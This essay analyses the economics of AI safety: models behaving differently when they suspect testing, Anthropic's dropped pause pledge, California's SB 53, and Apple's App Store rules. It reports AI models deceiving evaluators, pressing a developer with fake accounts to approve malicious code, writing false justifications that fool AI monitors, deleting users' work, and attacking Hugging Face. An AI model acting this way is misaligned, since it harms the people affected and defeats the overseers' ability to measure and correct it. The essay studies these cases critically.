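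Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the tasks it classifies as tests and 5% of the rest. If it classifies 96% of evaluation tasks as tests, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of about 0.3%. If it classifies only 10% of real tasks as tests, customers will experience a rate of about 4.5%, about fifteen times as high. Running more of the same tests would only make the 0.3% estimate more precise.

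It is mostly unknown how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), discusses Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators use tools that read some of a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from one audit, they found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. The criticism is fair, because buyers need to know the direction of an error to correct for it.

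To investigate whether a model behaves differently when tested, researchers can suppress the internal activity associated with being tested and repeat the test. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found more misbehaviour in some cases. The method is promising, but it depends on how well researchers can identify the right activity.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that re-created the situation. In them, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would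 harm real people. Some other companies' models gave similar results.

A model may behave worse in a test than in real use if it treats the scenario as fictional, or better if it detects that it is being graded. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Customers have less expertise and less access to the models, so they cannot settle that question either.

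Watching models during real use would avoid part of the problem. Companies often have one AI model review another's actions and the written reasoning behind them. But AISI found that several properties that make this kind of review possible are weakening. If a model writes a false justification for its actions, the reviewer may accept it.

### Promises a company can rewrite

Since customers cannot learn enough from tests, they might look at what a company has bound itself to do. Some commitments in AI resemble Apple's encryption. For example, a bank that encrypts its stored prompts with its own keys doesn't have to rely on Anthropic's good intentions for privacy. These arrangements protect the customer's data, but no technical control stops a company from training a more dangerous model. The promises that matter most to people other than the customer are therefore written policies.

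Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, was the most prominent of these. It set thresholds for dangerous abilities and listed the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". This looked like a costly signal, because a leading AI company that paused could lose a great deal of revenue and perhaps its position.

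Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has separate lists for what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and for what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit" to following the second list alone. It gave these reasons:

- **A pause by one company might not make the world safer.** If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.
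- **The thresholds turned out to be vague.** Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed one, so its results did little to persuade other companies or governments to act.
- **The later safeguards might be impossible for one company.** The research organisation RAND has described a level of security against the most capable states that is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.
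- **Governments had not stepped in.** American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would take its place, which customers cannot check. Any company could make the same argument about itself. Anthropic could also have foreseen the competition in 2023. A promise to pause would only put a company at a disadvantage if others kept going, so a company that withdraws the promise for that reason removes what made it a signal of commitment.

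Anthropic changed the policy openly and, by its own account, before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind. That was better than leaving the pledge on its website and quietly ignoring it. The new version also added documents that outsiders can read, including risk reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals on which Anthropic will grade itself. It keeps some commitments that apply only when Anthropic is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

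Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be "a living document". Both views can be right. The policy allowed for revision, so anyone who relied on the pause was also relying on Anthropic not to revise it.

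Anthropic has since revised the document routinely, issuing three more versions by 26 May, each with a marked-up copy showing the changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Updating the thresholds may be good science, since the old ones were vague. But a threshold does not bind a company that can change it as its models approach it. Apple can also withdraw a protection, as it did in Britain, but it could not open existing users' encrypted data by editing a document.

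On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported the charge that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to change the pledge. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

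The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably had different complaints. Their statement is also about the company's strategy and does not measure how Claude behaves. A customer who read it alongside Gray Swan's results from two weeks later would have read that Anthropic was unsafe and that its agents were among the most honest available. Both claims could be true, because an agent can be reliable for the person using it while its maker takes risks that affect everyone else.

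### When does reputation keep an AI company honest?

The reputation model also covers a company that claims to have a safety measure but secretly skips it. Its gain from cheating is the money it saves each year. For the invented company that earned 10 a year and had future profits worth 90, honesty pays only if this saving is no more than 90d, where d is the yearly chance that customers find out.

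For everyday failures, d can be high. Customers notice when an agent deletes their work, and many complain in public. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, 622 of which involved destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports, and software sorted them into categories, so they can't be used to determine which company is safest, but they do show that customers can see this kind of failure. If d is 0.5, the company should be willing to spend up to 45 a year to avoid cheating.

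The result is very different for rare harms. Suppose that skipping a safeguard creates a 2% chance each year of a serious accident, and that investigators would trace the accident to the company half the time. Then d is 0.01, and reputation justifies spending only 0.9. If tracing the accident took five years instead of one, the company would discount the loss further, and the limit would fall to about 0.6. Reputation alone would barely justify keeping a safeguard that cost 6% of the company's annual profit, no matter how many people it protected.

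It is realistic to assume that incidents will be discovered late and be hard to trace to a particular company. Anthropic found its January incident only in August, by searching its own records. If criminals used several companies' models to plan an attack, investigators might never establish which model had been decisive. The Hugging Face attack was easier to trace because the victim disclosed it on 16 July and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

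The size of a disaster barely affects the calculation. The invented company can lose at most 90, whether its mistake costs other people 1,000 or a million. A bad enough accident might also turn customers against AI in general. Careful companies would then suffer along with the careless one, so they would have gained less from their care.

Outside evaluators can improve these numbers because they can look for the missing safeguard before an accident reveals it. If embedded evaluators had a 20% chance each year of discovering and publishing the omission, d would be 0.2, and the company could justify spending up to 18 on the safeguard. This works even if most customers never read a report, as long as a few large buyers or journalists do. But it also requires customers to leave when they learn the truth, and Apple's sales after its privacy scandals suggest that they may not. If exposure cost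 the company only a fifth of its profits, the limit would drop to 3.6.

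## Could an AI company use safety to raise its rivals' costs?

Even if customers won't pay extra for the safety of others, a careful AI company could profit from safety by making its competitors spend money on it too. Apple did something similar with App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which cost Meta far more than it cost Apple.

### How the strategy works

A company usually gains when its competitors' costs go up, because they have to charge more or sell less. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares deliberately raising those costs with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss to drive smaller ones out of business. Predatory pricing loses money immediately, and the later profits may never come. Raising competitors' costs can be profitable right away, even if none of them closes, and it can be cheap. For example, a mandatory product standard may shut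 out competitors while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

*Exclusion and Antitrust* gives an older example. In 1914 the aluminium maker Alcoa allegedly signed contracts with electric utilities that barred them from supplying power to its competitors. Alcoa wanted to raise its competitors' costs, rather than secure electricity for itself, so that it could charge more for its own aluminium.

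In Salop and Scheffman's model, one large company sets the price and many small ones follow it. Suppose a new rule raises the small companies' cost of producing one more unit by M, and the large company's average cost by A. If the large company keeps its output the same, the rule increases its profit when

**A < M / (1 + e/((1−k)s)).**

Here k is the large company's market share, e is the percentage by which total purchases fall when the price rises by 1%, and s is the percentage by which the small companies increase their output when the price rises by 1%. The right-hand side is the resulting increase in the market price.

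Suppose the large company has 60% of the market, e is 0.5 and s is 2. A rule that costs the small companies $10 per unit then raises the price by about $6.15, so the large company gains if the rule costs it less than $6.15 per unit. If buyers could more easily do without the product, so that e were 4, the price would rise by only $1.67.

A company can therefore profit from a rule that raises its own costs, if the rule raises its competitors' costs by enough more. Buyers usually lose because they pay higher prices, but they may gain overall if the rule improves the product. Salop and Scheffman count only the gains and losses of buyers and sellers. A rule that stops AI models from helping to build weapons mainly benefits other people, so it could look harmful by this measure and still be worth having.

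### What Apple has and an AI company lacks

ATT fits this theory only loosely, because most of the companies it hurt do not compete with Apple. A shoe shop that lost sales on Instagram was collateral damage. But Meta does compete with Apple for app developers' advertising budgets, and it could not avoid the rule, because Apple controls three things that Meta needs:

- **The operating system.** The iPhone itself replaces the advertising identifier with zeros when a user refuses tracking.
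- **The App Store.** Under Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, Apple can remove an app that shares data without consent and expel its developer.
- **The default prompt.** Apple writes most of what users read when they decide.

An AI company has no such power over a rival's model. Anthropic cannot make ChatGPT display a warning or refuse a request. Adding a safeguard to Claude raises Anthropic's costs but not its competitors'. M is then zero, and the safeguard loses money unless it attracts customers or prevents losses for Anthropic.

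The terms an AI company sets for developers who build on its models are the closest thing it has to Apple's rules for apps. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it restricted the model's use in building competing frontier models. The restriction covered a tiny share of traffic, and a competitor with its own frontier model could use that instead. Such terms constrain a company more if it both buys from an AI developer and competes with it, such as the maker of a coding tool that runs on Claude and competes with Claude Code, but even that company can usually switch to another model. Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule had the opposite effect to ATT, because customers objected and OpenAI soon offered an alternative.

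Technical standards can apply to rivals too, but a rival can avoid the cost of a voluntary standard by not following it, unless large customers or governments insist on it. If banks bought AI only from companies with a certain safety certificate, a company that already had the certificate would have an advantage until others got it. Large competitors could easily afford the audit, so the requirement would mainly hurt small suppliers. So far, business customers have pressed AI companies harder about the customers' own data than about other people's safety.

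### California's SB 53

Legislation is the only one of these substitutes that can bind every competitor at once. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a useful test because an AI company publicly supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It is much stricter for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The description of the main duties below is based on *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared shortly before the bill passed.

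| Duty | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Protect employees who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it | No | Yes |
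| Publish summaries of each new model's risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law has each large developer write its own framework instead of setting a safety standard that models must meet. A developer that doesn't follow its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But it can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore not have stopped a company from withdrawing a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

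### Why Anthropic supported it

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It was the first large AI company to endorse it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). Anthropic (2025) said the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It argued that AI companies might otherwise be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the law would give them a "level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional".

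A company that wanted to burden its competitors would support a rule like this, which it already met. But Anthropic also said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices, and a rule that all the main competitors already meet gives none of them much of an advantage. The law mostly prevents large companies from saving money by disclosing less. For a company that was planning to do that, the law effectively raises costs.

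Anthropic's other requests are compatible with either motive. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, and it warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. Both changes would inform the public better and cost less for a company that already publishes long system cards.

### Who bears the cost of SB 53?

The most common objection is that laws like SB 53 hurt small companies. Day (2025) argued in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong* that regulating models state by state could place "disproportionate burdens" on start-ups. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, the investment firm a16z made a similar complaint about state AI bills in general. a16z owns stakes in AI start-ups, so it has an interest in lighter rules.

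SB 53 requires very little of small companies. A start-up that rents a model from OpenAI or trains a modest one of its own has no duties under the law. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold mostly has to publish facts that it would probably put on its website anyway. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told legislators that the bill should instead apply to risky models regardless of the developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model.

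The burden is most uneven among the larger developers. Suppose complying costs each of them $5 million a year. That would be 1% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, but about 0.01% for Anthropic at its revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

Even the smaller company would probably not raise its prices, because writing a safety framework costs about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that most of the theory concerns costs that vary with output. A fixed cost doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so it helps competitors mainly if it drives a company out of the market or keeps it from entering. The cost of a safety framework is unlikely to do either to a company that can pay for 10²⁶ calculations.

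Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. Its examples are rules on hiring tools in California, Colorado and New York City, so the figure does not apply to SB 53.

Larger companies have more specific complaints. The trade groups called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error. That objection is hard to take seriously for the biggest companies, since Anthropic earned $1 million about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The groups also said that hackers might steal the risk summaries that companies send to the state. This worry is reasonable, although the law lets companies leave trade secrets and security details out of what they publish.

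### Does it protect the public?

Supporters argue that SB 53 gives the public and the government information that only the companies had before. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, presents the law as a way to gather evidence before legislators choose stronger rules. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, which is usually sceptical of regulation, also calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

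SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Late amendments had limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, in most cases death or injury. Legislators had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

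These amendments made SB 53 less useful both for protecting people and for hurting competitors. Independent audits would have done more of both. An AI company that wants to use safety law to raise its competitors' costs therefore needs a law with real requirements, which those competitors will lobby against.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Three sets of rules cost more to follow than one, so the complaint about a patchwork of state laws is stronger than the complaint about SB 53 alone. Congress may override these laws. A bipartisan House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would let the federal government block the release of a dangerous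 model. A blocked release could cost an AI company far more than any report SB 53 requires. If Congress grants that power, a company whose own tests become the official ones would have a large advantage.

### Companies that control distribution

Apple can set rules for other companies' AI through its App Store, without legislation. In November 2025 it changed its App Store guidelines to require developers to disclose when they share personal data with "third-party AI" and get explicit permission first. The guidelines already required permission for sharing personal data, so the change mostly clarified that AI companies count as third parties. Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data* pointed out that the change came shortly before Apple's new Siri, which would rely partly on Google's Gemini.

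Like ATT, the rule uses a definition that suits Apple. An app needs permission to send a user's diary to Gemini for a summary, but it doesn't need permission to use the model Apple provides on the phone, because then the data never leaves the device. Using Apple's model does give users more privacy, so the difference is defensible, but it also gives developers a reason to choose that model.

So far the visible costs have fallen on app developers, not on AI companies. In *iOS App Review*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the maker of the app Tenkobo said that Apple had repeatedly rejected it for using Gemini without proper disclosure. The developer had added consent controls but kept receiving the same explanation. The developer answered the latest rejection with a video of the controls and feared that their company could go bankrupt. *My App Review Rejection* describes a similar experience.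 Both posts tell only the developer's side, and nobody has measured whether the rule has reduced the use of outside AI models in apps.

Apple also sets safety rules. Its guidelines require apps that offer certain chatbots to filter objectionable material and restrict access by age. In October 2026 Apple tightened its rules against apps that use AI to make nude pictures of people without their consent. *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, had found dozens of these apps in the App Store that January. In April the group reported that Apple's search suggestions and advertisements were steering people to them.

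This is safety for others, because the people in the pictures are usually not the app's customers. The case shows that a company that controls distribution can impose this kind of safety on every developer, including those whose users don't want it. But the company has to use that power, and the apps were in Apple's store for months after the watchdog's first report.

Among the leading AI developers, Google is in the best position to do the same, because it owns both Gemini and Android. It could require every AI agent in its app store to pass a safety test, and might choose a test that Gemini passes easily. Competition authorities would probably object, as several did to ATT. The requirement would also have limited reach, because people can use a chatbot in a web browser and businesses connect to models directly.

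### Who pays for the promise?

ATT let Apple keep a promise to its customers largely at other companies' expense, whereas an AI company that promises safety bears much of the expense itself. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from the public for two months in 2026 and then released a version that passes some questions to a weaker model. The most popular models change within months, so a two-month delay could take up a good part of the time a model would have been among them. A shortage of computing power may also have contributed to Anthropic's delay.

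However, some safety work improves the product. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which used a method that came partly from safety research. People compared models' answers, and the researchers trained models to produce the kind people preferred. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The trained models also made fewer false statements. They did somewhat worse on several standard tests, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax", but a change to the training removed most of it.

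The same is true of work that stops agents from cheating. An agent that deletes another team's file to free up space lets down its user as well as the other team. A company can recover the cost of preventing this, because customers notice the improvement. Refusing to help with weapons is different, because all an honest customer notices is the occasional harmless request the model refuses by mistake.

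Apple's privacy promise may have hurt it more than one would guess from ATT. Apple announced a more personal Siri in June 2024, postponed it in March 2025, and turned to Google's models in January 2026. Its privacy rules plausibly contributed to the delay. A model that fits on a phone is weaker than one in a data centre, Apple does not train on its users' private data, and it had to design its own secure servers before it could run larger models.

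Apple may also have fallen behind for other reasons. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in 2025 that the first version of the new Siri had not reached the quality Apple needed. A lack of user data cannot be the main reason, because Anthropic, founded in 2021, built leading models without a billion phones to collect data from.

Whatever caused the delay, Apple could make up for it by licensing Gemini, at a small cost for a company of its size, and keep selling iPhones in the meantime. An AI company that fell behind because of its safety work could not do the same, because its own model is the product it sells.
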